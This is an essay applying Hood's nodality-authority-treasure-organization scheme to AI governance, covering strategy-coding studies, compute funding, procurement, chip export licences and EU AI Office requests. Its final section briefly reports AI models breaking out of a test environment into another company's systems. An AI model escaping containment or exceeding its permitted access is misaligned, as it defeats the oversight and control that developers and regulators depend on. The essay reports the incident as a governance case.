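# Christopher Hood's NATO Tools of Government Applied to AI Governance

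## Hood's four resources of government

The NATO scheme classifies policy instruments, the techniques a government uses to pursue its goals. The British political scientist Christopher Hood set it out in *The Tools of Government* (1983). He sorted everything a government can do to learn about society or change it according to the resource the government uses: its position at the centre of information networks (nodality), its legal power (authority), its money (treasure), or its own staff and equipment (organization). The name comes from the four initials and is unrelated to the military alliance. Hood and Helen Margetts revised the scheme for the internet era in *The Tools of Government in the Digital Age* (2007).

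Some analysts now use Hood's scheme to sort the tools that governments use to influence artificial intelligence. Governments pay for the chips and data centres on which developers train models, buy AI systems for their own offices, license or forbid particular uses, and require companies to report what they are building. These tools are hard to compare because different ministries use them under different laws. Few published studies apply the scheme to AI, and those that do rely on definitions Hood wrote for much older kinds of government business.

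### A plain question and a model from engineering

The first chapter of the 1983 book, *Exploring Government's Toolshed*, opens by asking what government does. In the revised book, Hood and Margetts approach this question by asking what a government has to work with when it deals with the people outside it. Abdolhosseinzadeh (2020), in *The Tools of Government in the Digital Age*, a Persian-language account of the revised book that shares its title, explains why they did not instead describe how officials reach decisions or list the things governments care about, such as jobs, health and security. The description would cover only what happens inside government, and the list would soon become long and disorderly. Depaoli, Sorrentino and De Marco, in *Social and ethical shifts in the digital age*, point out that the categories had to be broad because Hood and Margetts wanted them to fit different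 political cultures and to allow comparison across periods and forms of government.

Hood (1947–2025) taught at Glasgow, Sydney, the London School of Economics and Oxford. Outside his own field, he is probably best known for naming the "New Public Management", a set of trends in how governments run themselves. He thought in typologies, and in Page and McLean's memoir *Christopher Hood* (2025), Margetts remembers him drawing a matrix on the whiteboard, adding cells with growing enthusiasm, then stopping to ask whether it had become too complicated.

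The matrix behind the NATO scheme owes a good deal to Andrew Dunsire, who taught Hood when he was an undergraduate at York. Dunsire had a background in engineering and saw administration as a control system. In All Souls College's memorial booklet *Christopher Hood* (2025), the political scientist Martin Lodge names the three components of such a system that Hood adopted: directors, detectors and effectors. In a heating system, the dial sets the temperature, the thermometer measures it and the boiler changes it. Scott, in *Regulating the Public Sector*, describes the equivalent in regulation: a rule or standard, a way of monitoring what people do, and a means of correcting them when they depart from the rule.

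The NATO scheme keeps two of the three components, detectors and effectors. Detectors are all the instruments government uses to take in information, and effectors are all those it uses to try to change something in the world outside. It leaves out the director, which sets the target temperature, because the scheme deals only with the point where government meets society. A government needs detectors to know whom to act on and whether the action worked, and it needs effectors to do anything about the problems it detects.

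### What government spends, and where it runs out

Each resource gives a government a different ability, and Hood describes the government as spending each one in a different kind of coin, up to a different kind of limit.

Nodality is the advantage of being central in the networks through which information and social contact pass. Governments have it because so many people write to them, complain to them and listen to their announcements. Abdolhosseinzadeh adds that a government need only be a central point in the network, not the only one. Governments use nodality by sending and receiving messages. Its limit is credibility, since a health warning does little if nobody believes the ministry that issued it.

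Authority is the legal or official power to demand, forbid, permit, guarantee or adjudicate. Its coin is the official token, meaning any recognised mark of that power, such as a court order or a certificate. Legal standing limits its use, since an agency can ban only what the law allows it to ban, and only for people the law covers.

In *'Treasure' and Cheque-Book Government*, a chapter of the 1983 book, Hood defines treasure as the government's stock of "fungible chattels", meaning anything it can freely exchange, including gold, banknotes and credit. Accounts of the revised book disagree about what limits this resource. Abdolhosseinzadeh gives the limit as fungibility, while Gestiopolis' *Government as a toolkit*, a short summary of the book's first chapter, gives it as solvency. A government reaches the first limit when it holds something valuable that nobody will accept in exchange, and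 the second when it has nothing left to pay with. Both limits matter when classifying subsidies, particularly subsidies in kind.

Organization is a stock of people and their skills, land, buildings, materials, computers and equipment, arranged so that the government can act for itself. Its coin is treatment, meaning direct physical action or processing, and its limit is capacity. Readers new to Hood tend to find this category confusing because every tool needs some staff. A measure counts as organization when the government does the job with its own people and equipment. A city that sends out its own ploughs to clear snow is using organization, whereas one that hires a contractor is using treasure.

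Gestiopolis also distinguishes the four by what they change. Messages change what people know and think, tokens change their rights, status and duties, and payments change their bank balance. Treatment changes their physical surroundings or their bodies, as when the police arrest someone.

### Eight kinds of tool in a tax office

Four resources and two functions make eight kinds of tool. Tax collection, a subject Hood knew from his postgraduate thesis on betting duties, illustrates all eight. Abdolhosseinzadeh reproduces a table comparing the tools of several government agencies, in which the tax column has an entry for every kind except the treasure effector. The tax rebate fits there, since Depaoli and colleagues list it among the examples of treasure in Hood's book.

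| Resource | Detector: how the tax office finds out | Effector: how the tax office changes something |
|---|---|---|
| Nodality | Members of the public send tips about evasion; officials read the press and the web | The office sends out tax warnings |
| Authority | Traders must register and taxpayers must file returns | The office issues assessments and exemptions |
| Treasure | The office pays whistle-blowers | The office pays rebates |
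| Organization | Officers check goods at ports and airports | Staff stamp legal documents for stamp duty |

Hood and Margetts give each of the detectors its own name. Nodal receivers pick up information that arrives free or at little cost. Governments use requisitions to demand information under legal power, and rewards to buy it. Ergonomic detectors are staff and devices that a government places where they can sense something, such as a turnstile, a scanner or a customs officer at a dock.

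Some measures fit under more than one resource. Abdolhosseinzadeh's table lists tax exemptions under authority, but his discussion of treasure describes an exemption as a form of payment to a chosen recipient. Both readings are reasonable, because an exemption is an official ruling and costs the government money. Inspection also draws on two resources, since the right to enter a warehouse comes from authority and the person who opens the crates comes from organization. Taeihagh (2017), who applies the scheme to online crowd work in *Crowdsourcing*, explains that an instrument can depend on more than one resource in Hood's model, and that analysts classify it by the main resource it needs to reach its goal. This rule settles most cases, but two careful people could still classify the same measure differently, because identifying the main resource takes judgement.

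### The subtypes that matter for classifying a lever

The detectors that rely on authority are requisitions, and Abdolhosseinzadeh describes several kinds. A duty to notify obliges people to tell the government when something happens or before they do something. A return obliges them to fill in a form about their affairs, as with income tax. Interrogation involves questioning a particular person or body and calling for its documents. Inspection sends officials to the premises, sometimes without warning. All of these carry the threat of a penalty. In many countries, for example, giving a false answer on a census form is an offence. Requisitions can also fall on third parties. Abdolhosseinzadeh gives the example of a 2005 European Union measure that let member states have banks pass information about certain people to the tax authorities.

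Detectors of every kind range from passive, where the government receives information that comes to it, to active, where it goes out and looks. A complaints hotline and a field survey both use nodality, but the survey demands far more initiative from officials.

Authority effectors take the form of tokens. The most important for regulation are permits, which allow a named person or a class of people to do something, and prohibitions, which forbid it. Abdolhosseinzadeh's table includes agricultural examples of both, such as import licences and a ban on moving animals during a disease outbreak. It also lists orders, such as an instruction to farmers to destroy weeds. A licence usually presupposes a prohibition, since nobody needs permission for what is already open to all. Certificates are milder. A government that certifies a training course or a successful exporter gives official backing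 to a statement about quality, without forbidding anything to anyone else. Hood and Margetts also distinguish directed tokens, which name their recipient, from blanket tokens, which apply generally.

Treasure effectors divide first by whether the government knows whom it is paying. Customized payments go to chosen recipients and include contracts and transfers. In a contract, the government pays for goods, services or agreed conduct. In a transfer, it gives money or assets without buying anything, as with a welfare payment. A grant can be either. Abdolhosseinzadeh classifies a grant to an organization that takes on temporary workers as a contract, because the money is tied to a task. Open payments, such as bounties, go to anyone who meets a published condition, so the government may not know the recipients in advance. The government can also use conduits, which are intermediaries that pass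 the money on, such as a farmers' association that distributes compensation to its members.

Governments can use treasure for detection by advertising rewards for information, commissioning surveys, or providing a service in exchange for people's details, as when job-seekers register on a public employment site. Abdolhosseinzadeh thinks governments pay for information mainly when publicity and legal demands have failed and the information matters enough to justify the cost.

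The remaining effectors also go from particular to general. A government can write to one person, address a group such as doctors, or broadcast to everybody. It can also use its nodality by withholding information. Direct treatment ranges from handling a single case to changing the surroundings of a whole population.

### Comparing tools by constraint and by cost

Sorting tools into eight boxes does not show which one to pick. Hood wondered in 1983 whether collecting tools was any more useful than collecting stamps, and he looked back on the scheme in *Intellectual obsolescence and intellectual makeovers* (2007). He offered two comparisons that help somewhat with the choice. Both come under what Hood and Margetts call economizing on bureaucracy. Notes on a 2007 lecture by Margetts, published on the blog ICTlogy, separate the two aims, which are to spare government effort and to spare citizens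 trouble, vexation and oppression.

The second aim calls for tools that constrain people as little as possible. According to Depaoli and colleagues, Hood and Margetts expect a government that wants to intrude little to use nodality and treasure where it can, and authority and organization only where it must. People can throw away a leaflet or turn down a grant, but they cannot lawfully disregard a ban, and a locked gate physically stops them.

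How well a tool spares government effort depends on how quickly it uses up the resource behind it. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a short guide from the International Public Policy Association (IPPA), notes that the four resources differ in how expensive and how renewable they are. The guide does not rank them, but an order follows from what each consists of. A government cannot spend the same money twice or send an inspector to two factories at once. It can, however, send a message to one more reader at almost no cost, and a prohibition applies to a million people as readily as to one. Together, the two comparisons put each resource in a different position.

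| | Uses up the resource slowly | Uses up the resource quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Constrains people little | Nodality | Treasure |
| Constrains people much | Authority | Organization |

These positions are tendencies, and some tools will not fit them well. Authority takes few resources only while most people comply, because enforcement needs inspectors and courts, which belong to organization. A government can also deplete its nodality by issuing false statements, because the credibility it loses may take years to regain. Treasure constrains recipients more than the table suggests when they cannot survive without the money. A university that depends on public grants, for example, is free to refuse their conditions only in theory.

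Depaoli and colleagues report that a government will generally want two qualities in a tool. One is precision, so that the tool reaches only the people it is meant for. The other is adjustable force, so that it reaches them no harder than the purpose requires. A general ban on a chemical is simple to announce but catches harmless users along with dangerous ones, while a licence for particular buyers is more precise but takes more officials to run. The setting matters too. For messages, Abdolhosseinzadeh lists the size of the population, how far people agree with the aim, and how much attention they are paying.

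### What the 2007 revision changed

Hood and Margetts rearranged the book when they updated it in 2007. The 1983 version covered effectors first and then detection. The 2007 version gave each resource its own chapter, and each chapter began with detection. The new order suited their conclusion that digital technology had changed detectors more than effectors. When nearly everyone carries a mobile phone, a government can find things out in ways it couldn't in 1983, but many of the ways it can respond are familiar.

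The effects differed by resource. For nodality, traffic records from phone networks and websites gave governments a new flow of information, and personalised messages became cheap to send. But governments also faced more competition for attention, and search engines came between them and the public. In experiments Margetts described in her lecture, 56% of answers drew on government sources when people could search the open web, and only a minority came from direct.gov.uk, then the British government's main portal. That is a modest share for an institution as well placed as a government, given that the questions were chosen to test its own websites. In *How rediscovering nodality can improve democratic governance in a digital world*, Margetts and John (2024) argue that scholars have since largely neglected nodality and that the growth of digital platforms is a reason to return to it.

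The internet strengthened authority by letting officials aim tokens at particular categories of people more accurately, but weakened it by giving citizens new ways to challenge official power or get round it. Some online businesses were also hard to regulate because even well-resourced governments struggled to detect them. Treasure was the first resource to move to computers, from the 1950s onward. Depaoli and colleagues say organization changed most, through labour savings and equipment that can discriminate, such as an electronic gate that lets some people through where a wall would keep everybody out.

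Hood and Margetts expected governments to use more group-targeting across all four resources. Group-targeting serves the aim of precision by designing treatment for a category of people that a database can pick out, which is narrower than a general announcement but broader than an individual letter. Margetts's lecture also covered the people it fails, including those who fit no group the system can identify, those who evade the system with false digital identities, and those who cannot or will not deal with government online.

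Hood and Margetts kept the four resources unchanged. They wanted a method of analysis that did not itself depend on technology, so that they could identify what technology had changed, and they held that many apparently new instruments "can be understood as old instruments in a new technological context". Abdolhosseinzadeh, summarising their reasons, notes that computers can do a great deal to find people who evade tax, but penalising them still requires a legal ruling.

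## Studies that count policy instruments in national AI strategies

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out what a country wants from AI and how its government proposes to get it. Many regard Canada's, published in 2017, as the first. By the end of 2025, 95 countries had one, according to *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026). The strategies often contain dozens of proposed measures, which makes them a convenient source for studying which policy instruments governments favour.

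Researchers usually collect the national AI strategies, mark each passage that proposes a measure, assign each measure to a category and count the measures in each category. At every step they make decisions that can change the totals, such as which documents qualify, how concrete a promise must be to count, and whether one measure can fall into several categories. They can take the categories from a theory such as Hood's, or they can derive them by reading the documents and grouping similar passages, which is called inductive coding.

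### Plans for AI in European public administration

Van Noordt, Medaglia and Tangi (2025), in *Policy Initiatives for Artificial Intelligence-enabled Government*, used inductive coding to find out how European governments planned to bring AI into their own offices. The article first appeared online in 2023 and covers strategies available by February 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

The team read 26 documents from 25 countries, using machine translation where a strategy was not in English. They marked a passage only if it explicitly concerned the public sector. They excluded a plan for more university AI courses, for example, even though government offices might later hire the graduates. After removing 94 passages that were duplicates or too abstract to classify, they had 816 initiatives, from 14 in Lithuania's strategy to 77 in France's. They sorted these into 15 types. Some initiatives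 fit more than one type, so they assigned 1,050 codes in total.

Better data access and management accounted for the largest share of the codes (16.9%), followed by ethical principles (12%), partnerships with private companies (11.5%) and staff skills (9.3%). Funding accounted for only 4.7%, or 49 codes. The shares varied widely between countries. Data made up 38.7% of the Hungarian codes, while the Netherlands, France, Finland and Norway together accounted for almost half of all the codes for ethical principles. The Czech strategy had nothing on the skills of civil servants.

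The small share for funding surprised van Noordt and colleagues, since public bodies often cite lack of money as an obstacle to innovation. They warn that awareness campaigns and guidance may achieve little without funding or rules to support them, but acknowledge that governments may announce funding in other documents. The figure also understates the role of money because training courses, pilot projects and research, which all cost money, are counted as separate types. Most of the 15 types are defined by the obstacle a government wants to remove, such as poor data or missing skills, rather than by what the government uses to remove it, as Hood's categories are.

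### Assigning five of the types to a resource

Van Noordt and colleagues present Hood and Margetts's four resources as their lens, but they never assign their types of policy instrument to those resources. The table below attempts this for five types, based on the examples quoted in their article.

| Type of initiative | Share of codes | Examples | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | 4.7% | A £20 million British fund for firms that offer new technology to government; Maltese support for officials who take outside AI qualifications | Treasure |
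| New teams or institutions | 7.6% | The British Office for Artificial Intelligence; chief data officers in Estonia | Organization |
| Data access and management | 16.9% | A Hungarian data market platform; a binding Czech plan for making public data available; Polish guidelines on anonymised data | Organization, authority and nodality, in that order |
| Ethical principles | 12% | Danish guidelines for public bodies; Estonian principles for responsible use of data | Nodality if they advise, authority if they bind |
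| Private partnerships | 11.5% | Irish hackathons and early-stage procurement; an Italian accelerator programme for start-ups | Nodality for the hackathons, mainly treasure for the rest |

Funding fits well, even if much of the money passes from one part of government to another. New teams fit less well, because a government that sets up an office adds to its stock of organization but has not yet used it to do anything. The Lithuanian plan for an AI advisory board is also a little awkward. The board would advise the government, so it looks more like a detector than an effector.

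None of the other three types fits a single one of Hood's categories. Improving access to data can mean ordering agencies to share it, running a platform or publishing guidance. Strategies often leave open whether public bodies must follow the ethical principles they set out. In partnerships, a government may be buying something or only talking to companies.

These three are also the largest of the 15 types and together account for 40% of the codes, so the published percentages can't be converted into shares for Hood's resources. Calculating those shares would require going back to the individual initiatives and deciding which resource each one mainly needs. Even then, some initiatives would not fit any of the four resources. For example, Germany promised to assess whether it could release data from publicly funded research, and a promise to assess an option does not yet draw on any resource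 in a way that affects anyone.

### A codebook closer to Hood's

In *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) come closest to counting instruments by Hood's resources. They examined the strategies of 22 countries and the European Union up to the end of 2020, covering AI policy as a whole and not only government offices. They found 1,829 measures and sorted the instruments in them into authority, finance, organization and information. They cite Hood and Margetts and the political scientist Michael Howlett for these categories.

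| Category | Subtypes | Instruments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Public investment (816), financial incentives (125) | 941 | 50.2% |
| Information | Data gathering and monitoring (187), outreach and AI literacy (82), certificates and labels (63) | 332 | 17.7% |
| Authority | Laws and other direct regulation (158), government strategies and guidelines (146) | 304 | 16.2% |
| Organization | Networks (154), new institutions (144) | 298 | 15.9% |

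The instruments total 1,875, which is more than the number of measures because one measure can contain several instruments. The shares in the table are shares of that total.

Finance and information correspond roughly to Hood's treasure and nodality, but the boundaries differ. Djeffal and colleagues put non-binding guidelines under authority, while Hood and Margetts would probably treat most of them as messages, which belong to nodality. They also put certificates under information, while Hood and Margetts count an official certificate as a token of authority. Moving both groups would raise nodality to 415 instruments and lower authority to 221. Treasure would still make up half the total, so the main result holds even after this fairly generous correction.

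Public investment is harder to classify because it includes government-funded programmes in education, health and administration. Hood's scheme would place such a programme under organization if a ministry ran it with its own staff, but the published totals do not show how often this happens. The codebook also drops Hood's division between detectors and effectors. The 187 instruments for gathering and monitoring data are mostly detectors, but the codebook puts them all under information, whether a government intends to ask for the data, demand it by law or pay for it.

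With those reservations, the mix resembles what Hood and Margetts would recommend to a government that wants to constrain people as little as possible. Finance and information together account for about two-thirds of the instruments, and laws and other direct regulation for 8%. The mix probably reflects the purpose of strategies more than a general reluctance to regulate, because governments write strategies largely to promote an industry and usually make law elsewhere.

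The 50% for finance is far higher than the 4.7% for funding in the study by van Noordt and colleagues. Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Van Noordt's team excluded money for companies and universities unless it served public administration, and classified research, training and pilots as separate types. Djeffal's team counted publicly funded programmes as finance, whatever their purpose. Neither figure is wrong, but anyone who quotes one as the share of "funding" in AI policy should explain what it includes.

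### From instruments to roles of the state

Djeffal and colleagues used their counts to compare each strategy with four ideal types of state. An entrepreneurial state invests heavily and builds networks, while a regulatory state relies on laws, oversight bodies and monitoring. A market-oriented state prefers incentives and voluntary standards over direct investment. A state that promotes self-regulation encourages companies to govern themselves through networks and labels.

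Each strategy received a score between 0 and 1 for each type, and a score above 0.5 indicated some resemblance to that type. Indonesia scored 0.90 as a regulatory state, the highest score in the study. Germany scored 0.75 as an entrepreneurial state and 0.63 as a regulatory one. Ten of the 23 strategies passed 0.5 on both. Djeffal and colleagues conclude that governments do not generally choose between promoting AI and regulating it. The sharper division is between governments that plan to do a lot of both and those that plan to hold back.

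The scores are relative, however. The researchers expected a regulatory state to propose more laws than average, and the average was low, so a strategy can resemble a regulatory state while containing far more spending than law. China, for example, scored 0.75 as a regulatory state although public investment featured especially strongly in its strategy.

### What a count of measures measures

A count shows which measures a government announced and in what proportions. It also allows comparison across many countries, which would take years with detailed case studies. But the count is of passages of text, and the measures they describe differ enormously in importance. The £20 million British fund and the Maltese support for officials' qualifications both count as funding initiatives, with no extra weight for the larger sum. A government that divides one programme into ten action points will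 look more active than one that describes the same programme in a paragraph. Djeffal and colleagues counted 219 instruments in China's strategy and only 10 in Austria's, and some of that difference must come from drafting style.

The choice of document matters at least as much. France had the most initiatives of any country in the study by van Noordt and colleagues, with 77 for public administration alone, but was among the least active in the study by Djeffal and colleagues, with 21 instruments in total. This is probably because the teams read different texts. Van Noordt and colleagues used *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, a long report whose subtitle refers to working towards a French and European strategy, whereas Djeffal and colleagues included only strategies that government bodies had formally passed. As van Noordt and colleagues point out, researchers have no agreed definition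 of a national AI strategy.

These counts also cover only what governments announce. They cannot show whether a parliament approved the funding, whether an agency enforced the rule or whether anyone behaved differently as a result. Van Noordt and colleagues complain that many strategies mix wishes, intentions and active policy, sometimes without making clear whom a measure is for. Djeffal and colleagues are similarly cautious about their finding that the United States resembles a market-oriented state. They suggest it may reflect how the American government likes to see itself, while its practice looks quite different.

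### Newer counts, and the four resources as a codebook

More recent studies cover more countries, but their categories are further from Hood's. In an August 2026 paper, Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies and three regional ones for goals, approaches and principles, recording only whether each item was present. Support for research appeared in 71 of the 74 national strategies and ethical use of AI in 68, while fewer than 30 focused on legislation and regulation. This method avoids giving long documents more weight, but it treats a strategy that mentions research once the same as one that devotes a chapter to it. The category "support for research" also doesn't distinguish between funding research, employing researchers and introducing them to companies. Faveri and Bhasin observe that newer strategies give more weight to access to compute, the chips and data centres behind AI, and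 suggest adding it to future codebooks.

Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, compared strategies from 25 countries and found that governments gave sustained attention to research capacity and computing infrastructure, with public-private partnerships as the main channel for investment. Subsidies, tax credits and requirements to buy AI were spread much less evenly across countries. Her eight themes mix policy areas such as the environment with instruments such as public funding, so they can't be used to count instruments by resource either.

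*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, a preprint by Azin and Zandhessami (2025), cites Hood in its literature review but takes its ten instrument types from a classification designed for innovation policy. It reports that 95% of strategies include research funding and 75% include regulatory frameworks, and that funding instruments make up 35% of all instruments. The text repeatedly gives the sample as "15-20" strategies, but a table lists 20 countries, and the percentages, all multiples of five, fit that number. More seriously, the method section lists public procurement as one of the ten types, while the results have direct investment in AI companies in its place, and the preprint describes a wave of strategies from 2021 to 2025, although the latest document in its table dates from September 2021. Its broad finding that research funding is nearly universal agrees with Faveri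 and Bhasin's, but its finer percentages are not reliable enough to build on.

Researchers have used Hood's four resources as a codebook in other fields. *Analysis of the application of policy instruments for close-knit county medical communities* applies them to health policy in Dazu, a district in China, sorting each instrument by resource and by the stage of reform it serves. *Policy text analysis of China's smart pharmaceutical regulation* is closer to AI because it deals with digital oversight of medicines. It found that nodality was the most common resource, which it attributes to this kind of regulation depending heavily on data and platforms. The paper suggests that treasure may be more prominent in AI governance because governments often use investment and incentives to develop the technology, and the figures from Djeffal and colleagues are consistent with this.

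Nobody appears to have published an equivalent count for national AI strategies that assigns every measure to one of the four resources as Hood defined them and to detection or effect. Van Noordt and colleagues list their initiatives and codes in an appendix, and Djeffal and colleagues have released their raw data, so a new team could recode both sets without collecting the strategies again.

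## Classifying compute funding, procurement, licensing and information-gathering

Classifying an AI lever carefully means identifying which resource the government uses, whether the lever is a detector or an effector, and what would exhaust that resource. Someone counting the measures in dozens of national strategies has little time to do this for each one.

### Fourie's table of options

Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, sorts AI levers by Hood's resources. The paper proposes a procedure in which officials, developers, outside experts and the people affected by an AI system discuss what that system does for society. Officials then choose a response. A table lists their options by Hood's four resources and by four levels of intervention: enabling, steering, compulsory and command. Here is one entry for each resource.

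| Resource | Level | Fourie's example |
|---|---|---|
| Nodality | Enabling | Ethical charters |
| Authority | Steering | Technical standards for co-regulation or self-regulation |
| Treasure | Compulsory | Grants conditional on compliance |
| Organization | Command | State-owned AI infrastructure |

Every resource has entries at all four levels. Treasure, for example, runs from pilot grants up to large-scale changes in public spending. This usefully shows that each resource can be used gently or harshly. However, Fourie's placement of mandatory public disclosure portals at the top of the nodality column is questionable, because a government can only make disclosure mandatory by using authority.

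Fourie lists two entries twice and marks them as hybrids, meaning they draw on more than one resource. Mandatory impact assessments, which require an organization to study the likely effects of an AI system, come under both nodality and authority. Procurement rules come under both authority and treasure.

A hybrid classification is easy to defend for procurement but weaker for impact assessments by Hood and Margetts's definitions, because a legal demand for information is a requisition, which uses authority alone. Fourie seems to count a measure as nodality when it produces information, whereas Hood and Margetts classify it by the resource the government uses to get that information. The government would use nodality if it then published the assessments.

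Fourie describes the list as illustrative and does not separate detectors from effectors. This section separates them in classifying the four levers below, applying Hood and Margetts's definitions directly to cases from 2026. These classifications do not come from any published study, and a careful reader could dispute some of them.

### Compute funding

Few universities can afford the computing power that large AI models need, so some governments help pay for it. In the United States, this is one purpose of the National AI Research Resource, a programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research. The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will jointly run an operations centre that the NSF created for the programme in September 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research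 Resource*). A month earlier, the NSF had announced a separate $100 million programme of state and regional hubs, also meant to give researchers and students more access to compute.

The NSF is using treasure here because it pays other institutions to provide a service, which Hood and Margetts call a contract. If the federal government bought the machines and ran them with its own staff, the same service would count as organization, as a city's own snowploughs do.

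Two details complicate this classification. First, researchers receive computing time, which is not freely exchangeable because they cannot use it to pay a laboratory assistant. Credits with a single cloud company are even more restricted. But the government still spends money, so treasure remains the best description of the resource it uses. Second, both universities are public, and their staff work for state institutions. In a federal country, the classification therefore depends on which government the analyst is considering. This arrangement looks like treasure for the federal government but more like organization for California or Texas.

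Compute funding is mainly an effector, because it allows research that would otherwise not happen. It can also be a limited detector if applicants have to describe their projects, because the funder is then in effect buying information about who is working on what. But the funder learns only about those who apply, and the companies with the largest models have their own data centres, so they have less reason to apply.

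Money is the obvious limit on how much compute a government can provide. Chip time given to one project is not available to another, and the hardware quickly becomes outdated, so the government has to keep paying. A government that owned its supercomputer would also be limited by capacity, since it would need enough chips, electricity and engineers to meet demand.

### Procurement

When a ministry buys an AI system, it spends treasure. Rules about what it may buy add authority over officials. For example, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI for national security tells the agencies concerned to ensure that any AI they adopt is reliable, steerable and controllable (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Officials must obey this rule, while a company meets it as a condition of sale and can choose not to sell. Fourie lists procurement rules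 under both treasure and authority, which covers both effects, though only treasure acts directly on anyone outside government.

A dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows what happens when a seller does walk away. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the dispute. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, but the two sides later failed to agree on how the department could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate legal provisions.

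Until then the department had relied on treasure. If it had simply stopped buying Claude, it would still have been using treasure, by withholding it. The designation is different because it also restricts defence contractors, who may not use Claude in their work for the department even if they pay for it themselves. In Hood and Margetts's terms it is a prohibition and a directed token, since it names one company. The whole episode is therefore a hybrid, with treasure as the main resource at the start and authority at the end.

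The department had plenty of money, but its use was limited by Anthropic's refusal to accept it on the terms offered. The department's authority was limited by its legal standing, on which the courts disagreed. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge.

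Buying can also serve as a detector, because a purchaser can insist on seeing test results before it signs. The ban on contractors needs a different kind of detector, because Claude may be part of a product that a contractor bought from another company. The department can enforce the ban only if contractors declare which models they use or inspectors check.

### Licensing

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and companies need a licence to sell the restricted chips there. In Hood's terms, the licence is an authority effector. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs many of those chips. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia-powered computers into China but maintained that the company had complied with the rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national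 security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never acknowledged the smuggling before.

In his opening statement, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott named three ways around the controls: smuggling, intermediaries in other countries, and remote access (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Each requires a different detector.

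Smuggled chips cross a border, so customs officers have at least a chance of finding them. This is detection by organization, and the number of officers and shipments limits it.

Intermediaries are harder to catch. A company in Southeast Asia can import chips with correct paperwork and pass them on to a Chinese customer. To detect this, American officials would have to know who controls the buyer and where the chips are months later. They could demand reports from the buyer or visit its premises, but American legal power is weaker abroad.

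Scott referred to reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. Because the chips never reach China, customs officers cannot detect this use, and the company that rents out the computers is best placed to know who its customers are. Remote access may not break the rules, and Scott spoke of people who "evade or outright violate" them. If the law does not cover remote use, the prohibition has a gap, and better detection would only reveal how much lawful use there is.

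Hood and Margetts would class the hearing as interrogation, a detector that relies on authority. House members had already questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours two days earlier. The hearing produced an important admission, but it came late and from the head of the company whose sales were in question. The admission also does not reveal how many chips are involved.

Issuing licences costs little, so this lever is likely to run short of inspectors first.

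### Whether any government licenses frontier models

Export licences apply to chips, but neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to obtain a licence before training or releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). China comes closer to such a requirement. Since 2023 it has required companies to register many chatbots and other generative AI services offered to the public, after a security assessment, but this rule does not cover the training of a model.

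Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, the US government asks developers to give it access to certain models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section containing this request authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, though Congress could still pass a licensing law. Before the order, some officials had compared their plans for oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

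Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, nevertheless calls the result licensing in practice. The White House finalized the detailed framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers.

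Hood's scheme helps narrow the disagreement to what happens when a company declines. If nothing happens, the government is only making a request, which is nodality, but if refusal brings a ban, it is using authority, whatever it calls the arrangement. Some evidence supports the second reading. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. That prohibition covered one model and did not create a general licensing system, but a developer that knows about it may be less inclined to refuse a voluntary review.

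The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws passed in California, New York and Illinois, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Most of their requirements are duties to inform, so they are authority detectors in Hood's scheme.

### Information-gathering

The European Union relies on compelled disclosure. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The main articles let the office demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

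The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received them and that a misleading answer can cost up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

A demand under Article 91 is a requisition and therefore an authority detector. An evaluation under Article 92 is a hybrid, because the office uses authority to get access to the model and then uses organization to test it. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistle-blowers. These are passive nodal receivers, which depend on somebody choosing to write in.

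An incident in the summer of 2026 shows why the office needs more than one kind of detector. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office later judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them requests for information about this and similar incidents. Hood and Margetts would recommend this order, since they favour using freely given information first and demanding more only if it falls short.

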